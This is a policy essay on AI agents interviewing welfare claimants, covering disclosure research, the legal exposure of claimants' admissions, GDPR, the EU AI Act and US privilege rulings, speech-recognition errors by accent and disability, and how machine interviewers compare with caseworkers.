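If people hold back because a record will last, they should be more at ease with a chatbot that says it won't remember what they tell it. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) tested this with 127 people. One chatbot introduced itself as a stranger that wouldn't remember the conversation, and the other as a companion that would. Each person had two sessions about a day apart, one about loneliness and relationships and the other about hobbies.

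When loneliness came up in the first session, people rated their comfort with the forgetful chatbot at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for the companion. When it came up in the second session, after the easier talk about hobbies, there was no clear difference. People didn't write significantly more to the forgetful chatbot or rate themselves as more honest with it. The companion also differed in other ways, such as its talk of growing closer, so the promise to forget may not fully explain the gap in comfort.

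The researchers logged every conversation with both chatbots, including the one that had promised to forget, although they didn't read what people had written. A benefit agent could also lead people to believe that no record is kept, even if nobody meant to deceive them, if it says "I won't remember this next time" and the agency files the transcript.

What people are told about data storage also affects whether they agree to take part at all. In *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, by Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, 157 people each read 12 descriptions of imaginary studies and said whether they would join. Anonymity mattered by far the most. People were less willing to join if the researchers would keep the data indefinitely than if they would delete it after two months, but willingness did not differ significantly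 between deletion after two months and after four years.

An agency can't offer a claimant anonymity, but it could tell her when it will delete the transcript. The results suggest that even a fairly distant date might reassure her. However, the participants only made choices about hypothetical studies and didn't disclose anything.

### What happens to an admission of cash work

A claimant in a US state already gets food assistance and has told the state that she earns nothing. From home, she applies for a disability benefit by talking to the agency's AI agent. It asks how she spends her days, and she says she has been helping at her cousin's café for cash "since March, I think", for about four hours a week at $15 an hour. When the agent thanks her for being so open and asks why she hadn't mentioned the work before, she says she needed the money.

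The system saves the recording, a transcript and a summary, and the agent's supplier may also hold copies. The summary gives her start date as March and omits her "I think". If she actually started in June, this error adds about 13 weeks at $60 a week, or $780, to the earnings she seems to have concealed.

Next, the agency compares her record with other databases. Her cash work doesn't appear in payroll data, so an earlier comparison would have found nothing. Now investigators have the café's name from the transcript, and the missing payroll entry supports the suspicion that nobody declared her wages. The disability agency might also pass the information to the office that handles her food assistance, where her earlier reports would look false.

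In the US, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 slows this down a little by generally requiring agencies to verify a database match, notify the person and let her contest it before cutting a federal benefit. The Act covers comparisons between databases, so an agency that only searched its own interview transcripts for signs of undeclared work would probably fall outside it.

Such a search could lead to accusations against many honest people. Software could easily mistake a remark like "I used to help at my cousin's café" for a mention of undeclared work. If 2,000 of 100,000 claimants mention undeclared work, software that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the others will flag 1,800 people correctly and 2,940 wrongly.

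The state may only ask the claimant to repay the extra food assistance. If it refers her to a prosecutor, the case will depend mainly on whether she knew her reports were false. Her explanation that she needed the money might persuade an official to be lenient, but it also suggests that she knew. Explaining an admission to a machine interviewer can therefore lead to leniency or help prove guilt.

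She felt alone with the machine, but a caseworker, an investigator and a prosecutor could all read her exact words, perhaps years later. She would have felt more exposed talking to a human caseworker, but might have left a much shorter record.

### Whether she can freely agree to answer

If the claimant refuses to answer, the agency can refuse to pay her, so one can argue that her disclosure is compelled. People agree freely only when they have a tolerable alternative, and going without rent money isn't tolerable. A box marked "I consent" at the start of the interview doesn't give her a better alternative.

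Agencies that use human interviewers have always penalized people for refusing to answer some questions, because they can't decide who is eligible without information. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the US Supreme Court let New York stop a mother's benefits after she refused to let a caseworker visit her home. The majority reasoned that the visit wasn't forced, since she could refuse it and the payments would end. That choice means little to someone with a child to feed. But whichever side is right, the pressure comes from the agency's control of the money, and replacing the caseworker with software doesn't change it.

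The reply justifies only the questions that the agency needs to ask. Needing to know what a claimant earns doesn't justify making her describe her marriage. A lawyer can check every question on a fixed questionnaire in advance, but not the follow-up questions that an AI agent makes up during the interview. The claimant can't easily tell which of these she may safely decline.

Machine interviewers also make people feel safer than they are. People are less guarded when they believe nobody is watching, and participants trusted Zhan's sympathetic chatbot while it collected their details. The claimant's agreement is therefore less informed than it would be with a caseworker, even if it is no less free.

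A machine can also keep asking questions indefinitely, and a claimant may think that each question she skips puts her payment at risk. This is mostly a design problem. The agency could limit the number of follow-ups and promise not to count skipped optional questions against her.

The complete record is less specific to machines, because agencies could record human interviews too. It can also protect the claimant, but only if she can get a copy. If an official claims that she gave March as a definite date, the transcript shows that she said "I think".

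The loss most specific to machine interviews is that no person is there to let a remark pass. A caseworker who hears about the café might decide that a few hours' help isn't worth writing down, or might interrupt the claimant to warn her that he would have to report it. Software could give the same warning more reliably. It could also ignore earnings below a set amount, but few agencies would issue a written instruction to overlook undeclared work. Caseworkers can be lenient partly because their leniency isn't recorded. They also aren't lenient with everyone, so losing that leniency would hurt this claimant without necessarily making the system as a whole less just.

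### What European law requires

European data law largely reflects the argument about pressure. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, consent is valid only if it is freely given. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent is unlikely to be freely given where there is a clear imbalance of power between a person and the organization handling their data, particularly when that organization is a public authority.

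A benefit agency therefore usually relies on another legal ground, such as a public task set out in law. A claimant in Germany has no right on this basis to keep her benefit while refusing to answer, but the law limits what the agency can do with her data. The agency may collect only what it needs and keep it only as long as necessary, and it must tell her who will receive it. Health data needs an additional justification. An AI agent that ends every topic with an open invitation to say more fits badly with these limits.

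Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A country can allow such decisions by law if it provides safeguards. An AI that only conducts the interview, leaving an official to make a real decision, would normally fall outside the article. But in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, Article 22 might still apply if an official simply follows an AI's credibility score.

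The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include evaluating people's eligibility for essential benefits and services on behalf of public authorities, helping to examine asylum applications, and assessing job applicants. The Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment. A voice agent that records a change of address could probably use the exception, but one that rates a claimant's credibility probably couldn't, because the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. An AI that chooses its own follow-up questions and summarises the answers is harder to classify.

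High-risk systems will need risk management, human oversight and automatic logs, and public bodies will have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, a claimant will have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

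Since August 2, 2026, developers have also had to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This disclosure prevents one kind of deception, but it doesn't cover who will read the claimant's answers and could even give her the impression that nobody will. The GDPR's requirement to tell her who receives her data does more to correct that impression.

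### US rulings on whether chats with AI are privileged

In 2026, US courts began deciding whether one side in a case can read the other side's chats with an AI. The relevant protections are attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit. Courts disagree about how far the work-product doctrine protects material a person prepares without a lawyer.

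In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected an executive's chats with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Bradley Heppner, who faced fraud charges, had used Claude to work out his defence when he knew he was the target of an investigation. The FBI later seized about 31 documents recording the chats. Rakoff reasoned that privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer and the chats weren't confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. The documents weren't work product because Heppner had acted on his own and they didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

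Rakoff announced his decision in court on February 10 and published his reasons a week later. Also on February 10, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026). Sohyon Warner was representing herself, and the companies she was suing asked for everything about her use of AI in the case. Patti denied their request. He wrote that a litigant loses work-product protection by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, and that AI programs are "tools, not persons".

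Other courts have since sided with Patti, as Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, explain.

| Case and date of ruling in 2026 | Who used the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner*, federal court in Michigan, February 10 | A woman representing herself | Protected |
| *Heppner*, federal court in New York, February 10 (reasons February 17) | A defendant acting without his lawyers' direction | Not protected |
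| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado, March 30 | A party to an employment case | Analysis protected, but the party had to name any AI tool used with confidential material |
| *Tate v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, June 3 | A party with lawyers in a commercial dispute | Chats protected, except for pages that weren't genuine work product |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court, June 4 | A defendant representing himself | Protected, and the judge blocked a demand to OpenAI for his whole account |

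Lee and colleagues, lawyers at Jones Walker, think the rulings differ mainly because the circumstances differed. That explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Rakoff thought that users gave up the confidentiality of what they typed into Claude, while the judge in *Assini* thought users could reasonably expect some privacy with such tools.

Commentators also disagree about Rakoff's ruling. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call it flawed and warn that it threatens the access to legal help that AI can provide. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends his view of privilege. As its title suggests, a chatbot can seem more like a conversation partner than a notepad.

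None of this would protect what the claimant told the benefit agency's own AI. Even on Patti's more generous view, disclosure to an adversary ends the protection, and the agency is her adversary in a dispute over her benefit. If she had rehearsed her answers with a consumer chatbot the night before, she might have a better argument, particularly if she was preparing an appeal. But a first application is an ordinary administrative step, so a court might well decide that she wasn't preparing for litigation.

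A legal-aid charity that uses a chatbot to interview clients is in a stronger position. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, because Claude might then have acted like a lawyer's agent. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) advises businesses to set up their legal chatbots as agents of counsel and have lawyers oversee them. A client needs to know whether a lawyer is responsible for the chatbot before she tells it about her cash work.

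Patti's order also shows that these protections depend little on how personal the information is. He kept Warner's ChatGPT use private but ordered her to sign releases for records from two therapists and a doctor. The chats were part of her preparation for the case, while her medical records were potential evidence.

### Protection against self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to give testimony that incriminates them. Whether it helps the claimant depends largely on what counts as force. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors couldn't use statements from police officers whose employer had threatened to dismiss them if they stayed silent. Losing a subsistence benefit could be at least as frightening as losing a job.

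Two later rulings make that argument harder to sustain. In *Minnesota v. Murphy* (1984), a man on probation had to answer his probation officer truthfully, and he confessed to a murder. The Court allowed prosecutors to use the confession because he had answered instead of claiming his right to silence. The same year, it upheld a law that denied student aid to men who hadn't registered for the draft, reasoning that these men were not compelled to apply for aid. A court could say the same about people who apply for a disability benefit, although it is harder to do without money for food than without a student grant.

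European courts have been more protective where the law compels an answer. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found a trial unfair because prosecutors had used answers that a businessman gave to inspectors under threat of punishment. In *DB v. Consob* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities can't penalise a person for refusing to give answers that could expose him to criminal liability or penalties of a criminal nature. Neither court decided whether stopping someone's benefit for refusing to answer is the same kind of compulsion.

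These rights protect the claimant if she stays silent, but not if she lies. If she says she has never worked at the café, she may commit a new offence. Her safest choice may be to stop and get legal advice, even if that delays her claim.

After *Murphy*, a claimant in the United States usually has to explicitly claim her right to silence. She might instead tell the AI agent, "I'd rather not get into that, it could cause me trouble." A caseworker might realise what she meant and suggest that she speak to a lawyer. An agent instructed to get a complete answer might rephrase the question and ask again. The agent should stop asking about the subject, record that she declined to answer, and tell her where to get free legal help.

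## Fairness: whose answers a machine changes or mishears

An agency can ask every claimant the same questions in the same voice, apply the same award rules, and still pay equally ill people unequally. One group may tell a machine more than another does, the software may transcribe one group's speech less accurately, or the official who decides the claims may find one group's records easier to believe.

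### How the gaps add up

Suppose two groups, A and B, each contain 100 claimants with the same disabling symptom. When caseworkers ask about it, 60 people in each group report it. The agency then switches to a machine interviewer, and the number rises to 75 in group A but stays at 60 in group B. If everyone who reports the symptom gets an award, the agency now makes 75 awards in group A and 60 in group B.

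It's debatable whether this wrongs anyone. Fifteen people in group A get money they were due, and nobody in group B gets less than before. But if the agency can afford only 120 awards and divides them in proportion to the claims, group A gets about 67 and group B about 53, so about seven people in group B lose an award because people in group A became more candid.

Transcription and the official's judgement can widen the gap. In the table, the software gets the symptom wrong for 4% of group A claimants who mention it and 20% of those in group B. The official then disbelieves one in twelve of the remaining claimants in group A and one in six in group B, perhaps because group B's transcripts contain more muddled sentences.

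| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the symptom | 100 | 100 |
| Mention it to the machine | 75 | 60 |
| Have it correctly on record | 72 | 48 |
| Receive an award | 66 | 40 |

### Who tells a machine more

Few experiments can show whether a machine changes some groups' answers more than others', because comparing effects between groups takes many more people than measuring an average effect. In the KwaZulu-Natal trial, people admitted sensitive behaviour 1.9 percentage points more often when they entered their own answers on a tablet, with a margin of error of about 1.65 points. If the researchers had split the sample into equal halves by age, the margin of error on the difference between the two effects would have doubled to about 3.3 points. The trial would probably have missed the difference even if the tablet had raised admissions by 3.5 points among younger people and 0.3 points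 among older people.

Some differences between groups are large enough to detect. In Cook County, women reported more sexual partners in an audio computer-assisted self-interview (ACASI) than to a human interviewer, while men reported fewer. When US military personnel spoke to a virtual human, almost all the extra symptoms they reported came from people who had scored low on a separate questionnaire. Socially anxious people seem to talk about themselves more readily to virtual humans than to real ones.

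The evidence on age and education is mostly about whether people can use the machine. For example, some participants in the ACASI trials couldn't read the questions. Most of the research on people speaking a second language measures transcription accuracy rather than candour.

Stigma and earlier discrimination probably matter a great deal, but the evidence is mainly anecdotal. For *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), Sakib, Rayasam and Dey analysed Reddit discussions of automated job interviews and questioned 17 people, mostly US students, who had taken part in them. One participant with ADHD had stopped telling employers about it because the adjustments they offered hadn't helped or had backfired. This person now asks to spread long interviews over several days and presents the request as a scheduling problem. A Reddit user who mentioned anxiety and ADHD to a company never heard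 from it again.

Neither story proves discrimination. But people who learn to hide a diagnosis from employers may also hide it from a benefit agency, where it could be the whole basis of their claim. A machine interviewer won't help much if they fear what the organisation will do with the answer.

A machine interviewer may help people who fear a human interviewer's prejudice. The NHS chatbot was associated with a larger rise in referrals among ethnic minorities, although the reason is unclear. One of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees liked that the automated format had "no interviewer bias", and another said she would prefer "a smart bot" to a rude recruiter. A Reddit user found recording answers alone easier than facing four people on Zoom.

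A claimant whose last caseworker mocked his accent could reasonably prefer a machine, but the software may transcribe that accent badly.

### How often the software gets words wrong

Researchers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of words the software changes, drops or adds, divided by the number the person said. This rate counts all errors equally, however serious they are. In an example from Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, a person says "I was at home". The transcripts "I was home" and "I was not at home" both have an error rate of 25%.

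Accents still make a large difference to how accurately machines transcribe speech. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent the systems transcribed worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English.

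Metzger and colleagues found that even as systems improved, these gaps narrowed by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight sets. Some newer systems were much worse than older ones for particular accents, in one case by 65 points. The researchers blame developers' habit of testing mainly on standard American English, which lets them miss such failures. The newest system in the study dates from November 2025, so later ones may do better, but an agency shouldn't assume that an upgrade helps everyone.

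Other studies cover people who are especially likely to need a disability assessment. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 systems on interviews with people who stammer. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on people with dysarthria (difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech) caused by cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites error rates for older people with and without memory problems. *TRIDENT* (2025) cites earlier work on Black Americans and speakers of Jamaican Patois.

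| Speakers | Systems | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black Americans | Average of five commercial systems, published in 2020 | 19% and 35% |
| Jamaican Patois speakers | Whisper, before and after extra training on Patois | 89% and 30% |
| Older adults without and with cognitive problems | Range across tests | 15–34% and 23–34% |
| People who stammer | Best and worst of 11 | 14% and 73% |
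| People with mild dysarthria | Best of eight | 1% |
| People with moderate dysarthria | Best of eight | 18% |
| People with severe dysarthria | Best of eight | 52% |

The recordings differ between studies, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The dysarthria figures come from only eight speakers, and among the four with severe dysarthria the average error rate ranged from 49% to 78%. Still, when even the best service gets about half the words wrong, a voice interview is useless. Alsayegh and Masood found that telling one model to write down exactly what it heard cut its error rate on severe dysarthria from 60% to 53%, which is still far too high.

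Error rates vary with language as well as accent. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) tested eight models on psychiatric interviews in India. Almost all made the fewest errors in English and the most in Kannada, with Hindi in between. An Indian clinic that tested its interviewer only in English would therefore underestimate its errors in Hindi and Kannada.

### How one wrong word changes a claim

Harrington and colleagues examined the errors transcription software made in about five minutes of speech from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. The recordings were clear, and errors made up around 10% of the transcripts. Most were substitutions, where the software wrote something other than what the man said, and 88.5% of those changed the meaning. In one, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

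Suppose the disability claimant answers by telephone, and the agent asks whether she looked into lighter duties before leaving her job. She says, "I did look at that," but the software makes the same mistake, and the official reads in the summary that she didn't look into lighter duties. Her doctor later writes that her employer refused to give her any. The two accounts seem to conflict, and the official may conclude that she changed her story to help her claim.

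An official who checks the transcript is unlikely to catch this error, because the sentence is grammatical and sounds almost like what she said. In the study, 26.5% of substitutions similarly changed the meaning but made sense and sounded like the original words. That is roughly three per minute of speech, although many would be harmless in a claim. Reading a transcript while listening to the recording can also lead people to hear the words in the transcript, even where the speaker said something else. The researchers, who have extensive training in phonetics, missed several errors in their first rounds of checking.

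A small difference in accuracy per answer grows over an interview. Suppose a claim depends on 20 answers. If the software has a 1% chance of reversing the meaning of each one, about 18% of claimants will have at least one reversed answer on record (1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>). If the chance is 4% for claimants with another accent, about 56% of them will (1 − 0.96<sup>20</sup>).

Speech recognition is especially error-prone with names and addresses. In the Bradford and Leicester recordings, the software got "Leicester" right only 8 times out of 13. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026), 15 models transcribed US street names and got 44% wrong on average. When the researchers used the transcripts to find locations, the distance errors were twice as large for people whose main language wasn't English. Georgia's food-assistance agent takes changes of address by voice.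 If it records the wrong street, a household could miss a letter asking for documents and lose its benefit for not replying.

Accurate transcripts can also count against people who stammer. A transcript can keep every repeated sound or give only the words the speaker intended, and Toyin and colleagues found that different systems were best at each. In one clip, a person says "I had therapy" with several repetitions. The system that was best overall at recovering intended words transcribed this as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat", which would remove the treatment from a claimant's record. An accurate word-for-word transcript would keep the word "therapy", but an official who didn't know about the stammer might read the repetitions as hesitation or evasion.

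It would be safer to give the official the intended words, note the stammer if the claimant agrees, and keep the recording in case of a dispute. Ordinary hesitation causes errors too. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition performance* (2026), the software correctly transcribed only 30–56% of repeated or broken-off words, depending on the type. But the men who hesitated most didn't always have the worst transcripts.

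### Matching the interviewer's face to the applicant

An animated interviewer also has an apparent race and sex. Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep Bias*, gave 215 Black and white people in Britain, Germany and the United States a simulated job interview with one of four lifelike figures. The figures used the same voice settings and language model, but looked like a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. Afterwards, the figure told every participant they hadn't got the job.

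On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated how much they thought their ethnicity had influenced their treatment. The average was 2.19 when the figure's race differed from theirs and 1.82 when it matched. Their trust in the interviewer, which they had rated before the rejection, didn't depend on whether they matched the figure. People who matched the figure on only race or only sex found the outcome slightly less fair (about 2.6 out of 5) than people who matched on both or neither (about 2.9).

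Lau and colleagues suggest that a partial match makes people examine the interviewer more closely. But they tested many outcomes, the effects were small, and nobody lost a real job, so this result may not hold up. They also didn't measure disclosure, so we can only guess that a claimant who suspects racial bias might say less at her next assessment.

The result doesn't justify matching figures to claimants. The agency would have to ask for or guess each person's race, which could raise suspicions of bias. Leaving out the face is simpler, and in earlier experiments people disclosed more to faceless ACASI than to animated interviewers.

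### Interviews that give no chance to clarify

In many of the job interviews that Sakib and colleagues studied, the system played fixed questions and recorded the answers, even though some employers advertised these interviews as AI or conversational. Applicants complained that the system never reacted. A student with ADHD said she normally relies on tone and facial expressions to stay focused, and that by the third question she was "already mentally checked out". Another applicant left out nuance because he thought the system couldn't handle it.

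Three non-native English speakers said the systems had transcribed them poorly. One tried to put on an American accent for such software, and another found it stressful to mask his accent when he knew the accent might lose him the job. Concentrating on pronunciation leaves less attention for the answer. A claimant who does this might leave out a symptom because its name is hard to pronounce.

These accounts don't show how common such problems are. Some came from forums where people complain about recruitment, and the volunteers may have had unusually bad experiences. The one-way format causes some of the problems. A language-model agent that wrongly recorded "I didn't look at that" might ask why not, which would give the claimant a chance to object. But if it only asked her to confirm its version, she might agree without thinking.

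Letting people correct the written answer could help more. In a second experiment, Sakib and colleagues tested changes to an interview system with 180 people. Being able to edit their responses made participants feel more in control and more competent. Re-recording was useful but sometimes frustrating, and having both options made it harder to decide what to do. The benefit agency could show each claimant her transcript before an official sees it. A claimant who can't read it would need someone to go through it with her, so another person would hear her answers after all.

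### Offering a choice of interviewer

The obvious remedy is to let claimants choose between a machine and a person. Someone with severe dysarthria could ask for a caseworker, and someone who fears a caseworker's prejudice could ask for the machine. Without a choice, some people may not apply. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, an experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower when the researchers disclosed that AI would do the matching. The experiment tested matching, not interviewing, but an agency that required machine interviews could lose applicants in a similar way.

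People can choose freely between a machine and a human interviewer only if both options are practical. The AI may have been popular in the Philippine hiring experiment partly because its waiting times were shorter. If the machine is available tonight and the caseworker in three weeks, a claimant with a speech impairment loses three weeks of payments by waiting for an accurate interview. The agency could prevent that loss by backdating her payments.

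An applicant's choice of interviewer also reveals something about the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Reshidi built using data from the same hiring experiment. In the model, applicants pick the interviewer they think will make them look better. If the firm ignores what their choices reveal, it hires more people, including more poor matches, and applicants gain overall. If it uses the choices as evidence, weaker applicants do worse than if interviewers were assigned at random, even when everyone knows what the firm is doing.

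The model doesn't carry over directly to a benefit agency, which isn't looking for the most productive people, but officials could still draw conclusions from whether a claimant chooses a machine or a caseworker. In the coin-flip experiment, people who had claimed more wins were more likely to choose the online form. Suppose 600 of 1,000 claimants choose the machine and 60 of them lie, while 400 choose a caseworker and 20 of them lie. An official might notice that liars are twice as common in the machine group and suspect everyone in it, although 540 of the 600 are honest. Some of the 540 may have chosen the machine because a human official had once treated them badly.

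The agency could hide the choice from officials and forbid them to use it. Hiding it would be difficult, because a machine's transcript looks different from a caseworker's notes. In the hiring experiment, recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The agency would have to put both kinds of interview into the same format and check that the formatting software didn't drop anything.

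Letting claimants choose their interviewer also makes it hard to compare groups. If older claimants mostly choose caseworkers and younger ones mostly choose the machine, a difference in reported symptoms could come from age, the interviewer or the kind of person who makes each choice. As a compromise, the agency could ask claimants whether they need or strongly prefer one option, honour that without asking for a reason, and randomly assign everyone else. It could then still measure how the machine affects the people it assigned at random. Anyone should also be able to switch partway through, since a claimant may only discover during the interview that the software misrecognises her speech.

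### Human interviewers also vary

Human interviewers are inconsistent too, and agencies seldom measure by how much. In the US National Survey of Family Growth, some interviewers helped respondents far more often than others. Caseworkers surely differ at least as much in their patience, their prejudices and the accents they can follow. A stranger may understand a claimant with severe dysarthria no better than the software does, and Alsayegh and Masood didn't test human listeners.

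Machines are also much easier to test than caseworkers. An agency can play the same 1,000 recordings to its software every month and compare errors by accent. It can't easily do that with every caseworker, and a caseworker who knew about the test might listen more carefully than usual.

But a machine's faults affect everyone who uses it. If one caseworker in 50 can't follow a Jamaican accent, about 2% of Jamaican claimants will be affected, and they can ask for someone else. If the agency's only speech-recognition system can't follow it, all of them will be affected. People also usually know when they haven't understood, and can ask the speaker to repeat. In the Bradford and Leicester recordings, there were 69 stretches of speech that Harrington and colleagues couldn't make out. The software wrote down a guess for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap.

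So a machine's record should be compared with a human's, but someone has to measure how accurate the human's is. An agency could record a sample of interviews, with permission, and have both caseworkers and the software produce a record of each. Independent listeners could then count how many important facts each record kept, changed or lost, separately for each accent and type of speech impairment.
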